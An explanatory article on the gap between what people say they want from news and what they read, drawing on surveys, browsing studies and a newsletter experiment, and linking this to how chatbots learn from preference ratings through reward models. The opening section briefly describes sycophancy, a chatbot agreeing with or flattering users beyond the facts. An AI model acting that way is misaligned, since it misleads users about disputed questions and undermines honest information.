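# Stated and revealed demand for balanced information, and what it means for AI models trained on human preferences

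## What are stated and revealed preferences, and how do they train an AI model?

Researchers find out what people want from the news mainly by asking them or by watching what they read, and the two methods often give different results. Suppose a reader says in a survey that news should give both sides of a disputed question. That evening she opens a news site, sees two columns about a new tax and clicks the one whose author she already agrees with. Her survey answer is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want, whether in a survey, a setting or a written request. Her click is a *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers that a person wants from what they choose, click, read or rate highly.

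Her survey answer is common. The Reuters Institute, an Oxford centre for journalism research, drew on its 2021 surveys for *Impartiality is still key for news audiences*, which reports that most people in every age group and country think news outlets should cover all sides without pushing an agenda. Her click is harder to generalise from. In 2026 the institute found wide support for the idea of impartial news alongside reliance on openly opinionated outlets. But it also found that in many countries the outlets with the widest reach include relatively neutral ones, such as public broadcasters and online portals.

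The gap matters for AI because developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, records of which AI answers people chose, rated highly or reacted to. The reader's ratings push a chatbot towards covering both sides of the tax question if they match her survey reply, and towards her own side if they match her clicks. At the extreme, ratings that match her clicks push it towards *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant.

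### Kinds of evidence and kinds of want

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938 as a way to infer people's tastes from their purchases. Economists have usually gone further and treated those tastes as the person's true interests, though when this is justified is still disputed. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) object to it in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, arguing that behaviour mixes what a person really wants with impulse, inattention, misinformation and error. They consider stated preferences imperfect evidence too, because people lose little by answering inaccurately and sometimes answer to make an impression. They think a good account of a person should explain both what the person says and what the person does.

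The preferences behind this evidence can also be momentary or reflective. A *momentary preference* is what a person wants at the instant of choosing or rating. A *reflective preference* is what they would endorse after thinking it over with relevant information. This distinction is about the kind of preference a person has, whereas "stated" and "revealed" describe how an observer learned of it. Clicks therefore don't necessarily show momentary preferences, and surveys don't necessarily show reflective ones.

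Behaviour can reveal both momentary and longer-term preferences, as smoking shows. Beshears and colleagues cite American figures for 2000, when 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had tried to in the previous year, stopping for at least a day before starting again. Smokers' behaviour alone therefore reveals conflicting preferences, since they both smoke and try to stop. Statements can also express either kind of preference. Someone who types "just tell me I'm right" into a chatbot is stating a momentary one.

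A rating of an AI answer belongs with revealed preferences, although it resembles a stated preference in that someone asks for it, as in a survey. The rater is judging one text they have just read, and an observer must still infer what the rater wants more generally.

Neither a survey nor a click measures a reflective preference directly. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that settings pages and survey questions fall short because people often cannot say on demand what they want from a feed. They have not yet worked out how their goals compete, and their answer changes as they use the feed. The researchers built a browser extension that helps people adjust their YouTube Shorts feeds. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received prompts from the extension revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative.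 This fits the idea that people's first statement of a preference is provisional, but the evidence is weak because the trial was small and the extension was designed to encourage revisions.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, draw the distinction differently, using stated preferences as a proxy for what users would choose after careful thought. That assumption is reasonable when a survey is the only evidence available, but a reader who says they want both sides may be giving a considered view or just the answer that sounds right.

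Their study also shows how to measure both kinds of evidence in the same person. The researchers asked American social media users aged 18 to 24 to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts for one minute and react instinctively, then counted their *engagement*. Engagement is a general term for measured user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, reactions, time spent and return visits. The participants then saw eight new posts from the same categories of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

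The final sample of 20 people can't be used to estimate how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people who did not have one. The scrolling task also measured instinctive preferences while the coin task measured ideal ones, so the tasks differed in the kind of preference as well as the kind of evidence. The result could mean that people act differently from how they talk, or that they want different things when they are in a hurry than when they have time.

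### What "balanced" can mean

The reader's request for both sides is ambiguous. *Balanced information* is content that gives the main facts or arguments on more than one side of a disputed question. The clearest example is a single article that gives the case for the tax and the case against it. She could also get both sides by reading a left-wing column on Monday and a right-wing one on Tuesday, though neither would be balanced. And some people who ask for balance mean a neutral tone, with unemotional wording, no loaded headline, and no sign of what the reporter feels.

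All of these meanings come up in interviews. The Reuters Institute's *The relevance of impartial news in a polarised world* found that most people want a range of views, especially on politics, though they see a risk in giving exposure to extreme ones. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that participants in the same study could also take a headline's wording or visible emotion in a television report as bias, which is a complaint about tone. The study drew on 52 engaged consumers of digital news in Britain, the United States, Germany and Brazil, enough to show the range of meanings but not how common each one is.

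An even-toned article can leave out one side's best argument, and an angry columnist can present the opposing case fairly before attacking it. The mix of views across everything a person reads is separate from both the tone and the fairness of each article. Kim and colleagues score a feed's "cross-cutting exposure" from 0, when the top posts all share one ideology, to 1, when they are evenly mixed. A feed made up entirely of hyper-partisan posts could therefore score 1 if the posts were evenly split between ideologies.

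Researchers call the column the reader clicked *pro-attitudinal*, because it agrees with views she already holds, and the one she skipped *counter-attitudinal*. Choosing pro-attitudinal content over counter-attitudinal content is *selective exposure*, whatever the reason for the choice. She may have a *belief confirmation motive*, which means wanting news because it supports what one already believes, regardless of its accuracy. Or she may think her side's columnist is more reliable.

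Experiments on the demand for balance test different senses of balance. Offering people a subscription to an outlet from the other side tests whether they want a mix of sources. Asking them to rate two chatbot answers tests whether they like a balanced text once they read it, though tone may also affect the ratings. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) changed what US voters believed about an outlet's slant and then measured demand for a newsletter covering its articles, so the voters were responding to the outlet's reputation. A person could easily want balance in one of these tests and not in another.

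Researchers report the results of such experiments in a few standard ways. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 44% of readers is four percentage points, although it is also a 10% increase. A standard deviation measures how much people in a group typically differ from the average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to just ahead of 54% of it. An intention-to-treat effect compares everyone who was offered something with everyone who was not, whether or not they took up the offer, so it usually understates the effect on those who did.

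### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The best-known way to train a chatbot on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then train it on examples until it answers questions reliably.

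A rater then sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they feel, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. Paid raters generally work from detailed instructions about what to favour. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) ask whether raters follow those instructions or their own values. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users by showing two answers side by side or putting a thumbs-up button under one.

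Lambert points out that the winning answer may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. Similarly, if both answers about the tax take the reader's side, her choice between them cannot show that she wanted to hear the other side.

Next, the developers fit a *reward model*, which learns from preference data to score answers and whose scores then serve to train another model. Typically it is a language model with a small added part that outputs a single number. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then

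P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a high score by itself does not mean that an answer is good. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula and the usual rule for fitting it. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln P(winner over loser), which grows as the reward model gives the winner a lower probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

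Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about the tax and 60 of them choose A. The best fit for that pair sets the probability at 0.6, and solving the formula for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A wider gap would fit the 60 better but the 40 much worse. At a gap of 2, the average penalty is about 0.93, compared with 0.67 at a gap of 0.41. The best-fitting gap would be zero for an even split and about 2.2 for a split of 90 to 10.

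The calculation does not include the raters' reasons. If A argues for the tax and B gives both sides, the 60 who chose A may have found it clearer, or supported the tax and enjoyed reading that they were right, or been tired and preferred the shorter answer. The difference is 0.41 in every case. It is also the same whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are torn and would each pick A six times in ten.

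A real reward model learns from many pairs, so its scores can start to separate an answer's clarity from its agreement with the rater, but only if the data include comparisons where clear answers win on topics that nobody takes sides on. Even so, reward models matched human choices only roughly 60 to 75% of the time in the work that Lambert and colleagues reviewed. Outsiders can rarely check what data a given model learned from. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with the methods behind it.

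In the last step, the language model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and hard optimisation can magnify small differences in score.

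Direct preference optimisation, as Gao and colleagues explain, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't capture the raters' reasons either. Many developers now have another AI model make some of the comparisons, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems. RLHF is only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can reward correct results directly. They have no such check for whether an answer about a disputed tax is fair to both sides, so the training signal for fairness still depends on the judgement of a person or another model.

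## Do people who say they want balanced news read it?

In most countries, more people say they want news that takes no side than say they want news that agrees with them. The Reuters Institute interviewed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 survey. According to its *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* (2026), 45% preferred sources with no particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their point of view and 15% preferred sources that challenge it. Respondents could also answer that they didn't know, as co-author Rasmus Nielsen explains in the institute's podcast on the survey (2026).

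None of these options is quite the same as balanced information. An outlet can avoid taking sides by reporting only what happened, without giving anyone's arguments, and a reader who wants to hear both sides might reasonably choose sources that challenge her views. The answers still help track changes in demand, because the institute had asked the same question six years earlier, in 2020. In the 40 markets it covered both times, the share wanting like-minded news fell by four percentage points, and the share wanting news without a point of view fell by less than that. The share who didn't know rose by five points, from just under 14% to 19%.

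In 24 markets, at least half of respondents wanted news without a point of view, and in another 16 it was the most common answer. But in seven of the other eight, people more often wanted news that shares their view. Nielsen gives Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand as examples.

Whether Americans appear to want balanced news depends heavily on what surveys ask them. *How Americans View Journalists in the Digital Age* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 US adults in April 2025. In that survey, 84% said the people they get news from should definitely report it accurately. Only 8% said those people should definitely express personal opinions about current events, and about half said they probably or definitely shouldn't. Yet Pew Research Center (2025) also found that 55% of Americans consider it important for their news sources to have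 political views similar to their own.

Someone could sincerely give both answers if she wants an outlet that shares her politics but doesn't express them. Others may object mainly to opinions they dislike. In a focus group that accompanied the April survey, a woman in her 50s was asked when a news source may give its opinions. She laughed and replied, "When they agree with my politics." Answers may also depend on whether the question is about "news sources" or "journalists". In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that asked about journalists, only about four in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat important that journalists share their politics, though the two years between the surveys could also explain some of the difference.

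### Who asks for like-minded news

*Who Wants Impartial News?* (Mont'Alverne, Arguedas and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Reuters Institute's 2020 survey of 80,155 people in 40 markets. Overall, 51% preferred news without a point of view and 24% preferred news that shares theirs. The researchers then estimated how strongly each personal trait was associated with each answer, holding the other traits constant.

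Political leaning mattered most. People on the right were eight percentage points more likely than people in the centre to want like-minded news, and people on the left were seven points more likely. Relying mainly on social media for news added two points. Younger people, women, people with less education or lower incomes, and those who were more interested in politics or followed the news more often were also more likely to want like-minded news. The difference for women was only one point, which the study could detect only because its sample was so large. All the traits together accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers, so knowing someone's age, sex and politics tells you little about which kind of news they will say they want.

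Mont'Alverne and colleagues suggest that different groups want like-minded news for different reasons. Politically engaged people may want it as a supplement to the impartial news they already follow. Women and poorer people may feel that supposedly impartial news has served them badly, so asking for news that shares their view could be a way of asking for fairer treatment. Coddington and Lewis add in *Why some people don't actually want impartial news* that young people can find impartial journalism formal and distant compared with the opinions and personal stories on social media. These are plausible guesses, since the analysis shows who gave each answer but not why.

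Joshua Benton notes in *How do you like your news?* (2025) that American liberals gave more extra support to impartial news than liberals in any other country in these data, while American conservatives ranked second in extra support for like-minded news. When Benton asked Mont'Alverne about this, she said that left-wing Americans probably endorse impartiality in the abstract, but that their support is more limited when the question is more concrete.

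Only a minority of people want like-minded news. In the 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute found that they were more likely to share and comment on news, check it many times a day and pay for it online. Counts of clicks, comments and subscriptions therefore give them more weight than a survey does, and could make the public look more partisan than it is.

### From campaign studies to browsing records

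*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of selective exposure to research in the 1940s, including work by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet. These three studied the 1940 US presidential campaign and found that voters mostly came across messages from the side they already favoured.

People can come across messages they agree with without seeking them out, however, as David Sears and Jonathan Freedman argued in a 1967 review. They accepted that audiences often lean to one side, but found no consistent evidence from experiments that people generally prefer information that supports their views. A Republican in a Republican town may hear mostly Republican arguments because of where she lives and who her friends are.

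In 2009, William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants. They found that, on average, people preferred information that agreed with their views, by a moderate 0.36 standard deviations. The preference was weaker when people lacked conviction in their views, and it reversed when opposing information helped them reach a goal.

Most of these studies gave participants a short list that included both friendly and opposing material. People rarely see such a list at home, where habit, search results and whichever site opens first all affect what they read. Pew's surveys of the news sources Americans use do suggest a sharp divide, though they also rely on self-reports. In Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use and trust Fox News, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, Newsmax and Breitbart,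 while Democrats favoured a longer list of other sources.

Researchers can check survey answers about news habits by paying volunteers to install software that records the sites they visit. *Media Measurement Matters* (Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies of this kind, most of which found that people's news reading was less politically divided than surveys suggest. Americans often visited sites on their own side, but they also regularly read mainstream and centrist sites, and even sites on the opposing side. Studies in Israel, Germany and Spain found similar habits.

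Some researchers disagree about how to count visits to portals such as MSN and AOL. Many people visit these sites for reasons other than political news, so treating every visit as a choice of centrist news makes people look more moderate than they are. Wittenberg and colleagues left those two portals out of their main analysis. Including them made participants look only slightly less polarised, so the portals do not explain the overlap in their data.

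### The same people measured both ways

Wittenberg and colleagues compared what people say with what they read by linking survey answers to browsing records for the same individuals. The media analytics company comScore recruited 3,513 American adults for the study in February 2018. The browsing records included at least one visit to a news site for 3,354 of them, and covered about 1.4 million news visits in the month before the survey. The group was unrepresentative of the country, with 57% Democrats, 33% Republicans and about three-quarters holding a college degree.

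The study measured stated preference with a single question. Participants said which television channel they preferred: Fox News (conservative), MSNBC (liberal), or the Food Network, which stood for entertainment.

To measure revealed preference, the researchers used browsing records to calculate the share of each person's web visits that went to news sites and the average slant of those sites. The slant scores, which other researchers had derived from the politics of the Facebook users who shared links to each site, run from roughly −1 for the most liberal audience to 1 for the most conservative. MSNBC scores −0.81, the *New York Times* −0.55, CNN −0.27, Yahoo News 0.05 and Fox News 0.78. The researchers classified a person's news diet as liberal if its average was more liberal than CNN's score, conservative if it was more conservative than Yahoo News's, and moderate if it fell in between.

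Averaging the scores of the sites people visit can hide differences in what they read. A person who splits her visits evenly between Fox News and MSNBC scores (0.78 − 0.81) / 2, or about −0.02, and falls in the same moderate group as someone who reads only centrist sites.

The percentages below come from the researchers' counts and show how people with each stated preference actually browsed.

| Preferred channel | Liberal diet | Moderate diet | Conservative diet |
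|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC (1,688 people) | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Food Network (789 people) | 34% | 53% | 14% |
| Fox News (873 people) | 14% | 47% | 39% |

Stated preferences do help predict what people read. People who chose Fox News were about eight times as likely as those who chose MSNBC to have a conservative news diet. But about half of each partisan group had a moderate diet. The survey answers alone would have suggested far more one-sided reading than the software recorded. The usual worry is the opposite, that people claim to be more open-minded than they are.

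Wittenberg and colleagues summarise the similarity with an overlapping coefficient, which is 0 when two groups' distributions don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. Adding the smaller of the MSNBC and Fox News figures in each column of the table gives a rough estimate of 14% + 47% + 5% = 66%, or 0.66. Using each person's exact average instead of three broad groups, the researchers got 0.59. Comparing individual visits gave 0.64, meaning that almost two-thirds of the two groups' news visits overlapped in slant, and many went to the same popular sites.

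The survey question overstated partisan selection for some people but understated it for others. Of the people who chose the Food Network, 47% had a liberal or conservative news diet. About a third of the people with the most one-sided diets, whether liberal or conservative, did not choose the partisan channel that matched their reading.

The overlap does not prove that people seek out both sides. The survey offered no neutral channel, so a reader of centrist news had to pick one of two partisan channels or a cookery channel. The question was about television, but the software mostly recorded browsing on desktop computers. Someone might watch Fox News every evening and still read Yahoo News at work. The slant scores also apply to whole sites, so a conservative who visits the *New York Times* for its sports coverage adds a liberal visit to her record. Even when the researchers kept only pages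 likely to contain serious news, though, moderate diets were still the most common.

They also did not ask anyone whether they wanted balanced news. Their results bear on how accurately people describe their own news habits, a narrower question than whether people who ask for balanced news go on to read it. Answering the broader question directly would require asking people whether they want balanced news and linking their answers to a record of the articles they opened.

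### Free choice and forced assignment

The browsing records were part of a larger experiment. It used a design that de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues had introduced to solve a problem in studying partisan news. If Fox News readers are more conservative than other people, the articles may have persuaded them, or conservatives may have been more likely to choose Fox News. Assigning articles at random shows the articles' effects, but it forces some people to read things they would never pick. It is more realistic to let everyone choose, but then the groups already differ before reading.

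In this design, participants first say which source they prefer. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a free-choice group, whose members pick a source, or a forced group, whose members read a source assigned at random. Because everyone has stated a preference, the researchers can estimate the effect of Fox News separately for people who prefer it, people who prefer MSNBC and people who would rather read about food. The free-choice group also shows how often people pick the source they said they preferred.

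In the original experiment, the partisan articles were about legalising marijuana, and the Fox News and MSNBC versions were nearly identical except for the side they took. The articles had the largest effect on people who would have chosen entertainment. One reading session shifted their opinions by up to nearly half the existing gap between the two partisan audiences. People who preferred partisan news moved less, but articles from the opposing channel could sometimes bring the two sides closer together.

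Wittenberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with articles about school vouchers and charter schools, and found that the result depended on how they sorted people. When they sorted people by stated preference, Fox News fans moved 0.04 towards the liberal end of a scale from 0 to 1 after reading MSNBC, and MSNBC fans moved 0.02 towards the conservative end after reading Fox News. Articles from their own side had no detectable effect. When they sorted people by browsing, those whose browsing leaned liberal moved 0.04 in the liberal direction after reading MSNBC, and those whose browsing leaned conservative moved 0.06 in the conservative direction after reading Fox News. Neither group responded to articles from the other side.

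Someone who saw only the survey answers might conclude that partisans are open to persuasion by their opponents, but the browsing records alone might lead to the opposite conclusion. I would not put much weight on either, because the effects and the groups were small, and the 0.06 figure fell to 0.01 once the researchers adjusted for age, party and other traits.

The result was clearer in the free-choice group, where most people picked the source they had named a few minutes earlier. Their stated preferences predicted their choices in the survey much better than they predicted their browsing at home. A choice in an experiment counts as a revealed preference, but these choices were closer to survey answers than to everyday behaviour. One likely cause is that both tasks offered the same short menu of three sources.

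### Why answers and behaviour differ

One explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data* (Konitzer, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys with records from meters on the televisions of about 40,000 American households. The share of people who told Pew they had got news from Fox News in the past week was about 3.5 times the share who watched it for at least six minutes in a row in any week of 2019, and for MSNBC the ratio was about three. The survey questions weren't limited to television, so clips and websites may account for part of the gap.

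Konitzer and colleagues think social desirability is probably the main cause of this misreporting. People overstated their news viewing but understated their use of social media. In 2018, 68% told Pew that they used Facebook, while tracking data showed that 83% did. This supports the explanation, since people would make both errors if they thought following the news sounded good and scrolling through Facebook did not.

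Impartial news seems to carry the same kind of approval. When the Reuters Institute asked what news other people should mainly get, the answers almost perfectly matched what people said they wanted for themselves. The answers may still be sincere, since a person can believe in a norm and also want to follow it. Americans also admit to falling short of a norm. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about 80% consider it extremely or very important for people to stay informed about topics such as voting and the healthcare system, but far fewer describe themselves as that well informed.

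The answer that makes a good impression also depends on the audience. A committed Republican may name Fox News to show which side she is on, even if she seldom watches it. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility, which could explain why people who name a partisan channel often have moderate news diets. Social desirability could therefore inflate stated demand for balance in one survey and for partisan news in another.

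Poor recall explains less. If people forgot what they had watched, they should report too little news, but they report too much. More likely, they don't try to remember and instead estimate from a general sense of how interested they are. That would also explain why surveys can miss changes in behaviour. In tracking data, the share of Facebook users who read any news there fell from 38% in 2016 to 28% in 2018, but Pew's surveys did not pick up the drop. Recall can't explain much of the mismatch in the comScore study, however, because people can name a favourite channel without remembering what they watched last week.

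Low interest in politics has better support. A Pew survey reported by The Jerusalem Post (2025) found that only 36% of Americans follow the news all or most of the time. In the comScore study, news sites made up 17% of web visits among people who preferred MSNBC, 16% among those who preferred Fox News and 13% among those who preferred the Food Network. These figures overstate news reading, since news sites also publish entertainment. The differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for background and how much news people said they read, so preferring a news channel was not a sign that someone read a lot of news.

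People who read little news are likely to get it from whatever is popular or convenient. In the browsing data, 25 sites received 79% of the news visits that the researchers could score, and Yahoo News and CNN together received a quarter. Much of the overlap between the two sides may therefore come from convenience rather than a wish to hear opposing views. People who knew more about politics and paid more attention to national news browsed more in line with their stated preference, which fits this explanation.

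Vague wording affects all of these comparisons. In 2018, Pew asked how often people got news from social media, and 20% said often, 27% sometimes, 21% hardly ever and 32% never. Pew's write-up began with the roughly two-thirds who got news there at least occasionally, but as Konitzer and colleagues point out, it could just as accurately have begun with the more than half who hardly ever or never did. Questions about intentions are even more open to interpretation. In a 2020 poll, 41% of registered voters said they tried to watch President Trump's daily coronavirus briefings live, but only about 3% of the population actually watched them live.

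"No particular point of view" may be the vaguest phrase of all, because people disagree about which outlets it describes. Nielsen points out that some people who ask for such news rely mainly on outlets they consider neutral but others would call partisan. A viewer who thinks Fox News is impartial can consistently ask for impartial news and watch Fox News every night. A browsing record will show her visits but not what she believes about the channel. Experiments such as Chopra, Haaland and Roth's newsletter study are better suited to finding out whether she watches because she trusts it or because she enjoys being agreed with.

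## Do readers choose agreeable news because they like it or because they trust it?

Economists have formally modeled two main explanations for why people choose news that agrees with them. Readers may enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, or they may want accurate news and judge the outlets that agree with them to be more accurate.

### Two models of the demand for slanted news

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers dislike slant, the selection of details that favour one impression, because it takes effort to work out the truth from a slanted story. They also assume that readers dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two newspapers could slant this story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One warns of a recession, leaves out the earlier figure and quotes an economist who finds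 the news ominous. The other promises a turnaround, mentions only the rise of 0.2 points and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper in this model is

u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading the news, s is the amount of slant, n is the story as printed, b is what the reader believes and P is the price. The weights c and k measure how much she minds slant and contradiction. If the facts are d, the printed story is n = d + s, and a little calculus gives the slant she likes best:

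s = k·(b − d) / (c + k)

Suppose a reader rates the economy at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the facts point to 4. If she minds slant and being contradicted equally, she would most like to read news that rates it at 6. If she doesn't mind being contradicted at all, k is zero and she would prefer news that rates it at 4.

Competition doesn't eliminate slant in this model. When all readers share a belief, rival newspapers still slant towards it but charge less. When readers disagree, each newspaper slants towards a different side, although someone who reads both can still get an accurate picture.

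*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows how news could become slanted even if no reader enjoys agreement. In its model, readers are unsure how good an outlet is and judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a tax cut will raise growth. She thinks a new outlet is equally likely to be an expert, which is always right, or a guesser, which is right half the time. To her, there is an 80% chance that an expert would report that the cut will raise growth, and a 50% chance that a guesser would. If the outlet reports that it will, her probability that the outlet is an expert rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 62%. If it reports the opposite, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%.

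Her neighbour, who thinks the cut will probably fail, would rate the same outlet the other way round. Both reason correctly from their beliefs. An outlet that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant where readers later get independent evidence of the truth.

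*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) describes a third explanation, called delegation. A busy conservative may want a newspaper that endorses a left-wing candidate only when the case is overwhelming, because she would use that threshold herself if she had time to study all the facts. She therefore reads a conservative newspaper for its judgment, not for pleasure or because she thinks other newspapers lie.

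### Why reading records can't separate the motives

All three explanations predict that a conservative will tend to read conservative news, so we can't distinguish them from records of what she reads. Asking her which outlets she trusts doesn't settle it either. People report more trust in outlets on their own side, but they might read an outlet because they trust it, or come to trust it because they enjoy it.

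Researchers can sometimes observe how an outlet's audience changes when its politics change. Chopra, Haaland and Roth, whose newsletter study the first section introduced, point out that such shifts affect how much people trust the outlet as well as how much they agree with it. The shifts can also coincide with other changes, such as a move towards entertainment. A better test needs an outlet that becomes less accurate and more agreeable at the same time, with readers who know about both changes.

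### The newsletter experiment

Chopra, Haaland and Roth ran such a test in late 2021 with about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. Participants saw two findings from a report by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan body that estimates the effects of bills for Congress. The office had found that a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which helped the Democrats' case, and would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs, which helped the Republicans'.

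The *Boston Herald*, a regional newspaper, had published one article about the report that gave only the job losses and another, four days later, that gave both figures. The researchers then told each participant about one of these articles, chosen at random, and did not mention bias.

A second experiment, with different participants, used a Republican healthcare bill from 2017. The budget office had estimated that the bill would cut the federal deficit by $119 billion and leave 23 million more people uninsured. The *Herald* had reported both effects in an article about the House's version of the bill, but only the rise in uninsured people in an article about the Senate's version, so this time the one-sided article favoured the Democrats.

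The researchers then offered everyone the same free one-month subscription to a weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy. They sent the newsletter to those who accepted. After deciding, participants rated how accurate and how slanted they expected the newsletter to be.

The *Herald* suited the experiment because few participants had firm opinions about it, so a sentence about one article could change what they thought of the newspaper. Only 3% had read it in the previous year. In a separate sample, 44% were unsure which way it leaned, compared with 8% for Fox News.

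Participants had seen both findings, so they could tell that the one-sided article had left one out. People who want only accuracy should want the newsletter less whichever party the omission helped, while people who want only confirmation should want it more if the omission helped their own party and less if it helped the other.

In the results table, the range in the fourth column is a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how large or small the true effect could plausibly be. The last column shows the change in how accurate people expected the newsletter to be.

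| Voters and direction of bias | Sign-ups after balanced coverage | Change after one-sided coverage | Plausible range | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, bias to the right | 18.1% | −8.6 points | −11.9 to −5.3 | −0.90 standard deviations |
| Biden voters, bias to the left | 18.9% | −2.6 points | −6.4 to +1.2 | −0.72 standard deviations |
| Trump voters, bias to the left | 19.1% | −5.2 points | −10.0 to −0.4 | −0.54 standard deviations |
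| Trump voters, bias to the right | 16.2% | +0.5 points | −3.6 to +4.5 | −0.17 standard deviations |

Bias against voters' own side cut sign-ups by nearly half among Biden voters and by more than a quarter among Trump voters. Bias towards their own side had no statistically significant effect in either group. Neither a desire for accuracy nor a desire for confirmation fits this pattern well on its own. If readers wanted only accuracy, both kinds of bias should have reduced sign-ups in both groups. If they wanted only confirmation, sign-ups should have fallen when the bias was against their side and risen when it was in their favour.

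The Biden voters provide the better evidence for a belief confirmation motive. They rated the newsletter as much less accurate in both experiments. If they cared only about accuracy, and each standard deviation drop in perceived accuracy reduced sign-ups by the same amount, the fall of 8.6 points in the first experiment would imply a fall of about 6.9 points in the second, but the actual fall was 2.6 points.

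The Trump voters are harder to interpret. They barely lowered their opinion of the *Herald*'s accuracy when it left out a fact that helped the Democrats. If they cared only about accuracy, their sign-ups would have fallen by less than two points, and the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. Their unequal accuracy ratings roughly fit Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. The fall of 5.2 points is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant at the usual level only after the researchers adjust for age, education and other traits.

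### How much weight each motive carries

To compare the two motives, the researchers fitted a discrete-choice model, which treats signing up as a yes-or-no decision based on what the newsletter is worth to a person:

value = baseline + α × perceived accuracy + β × perceived agreement + chance

The person signs up if the value is at least zero. The researchers estimated α, the weight on accuracy, and β, the weight on agreement with the person's own side. They used only the differences in ratings that came from the random assignment. Comparing ratings with sign-ups directly would not work, because someone who already likes the newsletter may call it accurate for that reason. One-sided coverage lowered perceived accuracy in both experiments but shifted perceived slant in opposite directions, so the researchers could separate the two weights.

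The estimates per standard deviation were 0.241 for accuracy and 0.345 for agreement, so accuracy's share of the total is about 0.41. Chopra and colleagues describe the two motives as about equally important, which is fair only as a rough description because the margin of error for that share runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Accuracy's estimated share was 0.35 for Biden voters and 0.58 for Trump voters, but the data are too noisy to show a real difference. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, Biden voters without a college degree seemed to respond almost entirely to agreement, while those with a degree gave the two motives similar weight.

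More than 80% of people in every group declined the newsletter, even after hearing that the *Herald* had reported both facts. Most apparently did not want weekly emails about economic policy from a Boston newspaper, whatever its slant, so not every refusal counts as a rejection of balance. The weights come from the minority whose decision could go either way and are little guide to everyone else's preferences.

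Being misinformed also did readers little harm in this setting. Chopra and colleagues note that accuracy may matter more for financial news, where readers bear the losses from their own mistakes. And signing up for a newsletter doesn't mean reading it.

The researchers also asked participants to explain their decision in their own words. Roughly 17% of subscribers who had heard about balanced coverage cited the lack of bias, compared with about 6% of subscribers who had heard about one-sided coverage. Subscribers in the one-sided group tended to give generic reasons instead. Perhaps different people signed up in the two groups, or perhaps people prefer not to describe themselves as wanting slanted news. If the second explanation is right, asking readers why they chose an outlet is a poor way to find out whether they want their views confirmed.

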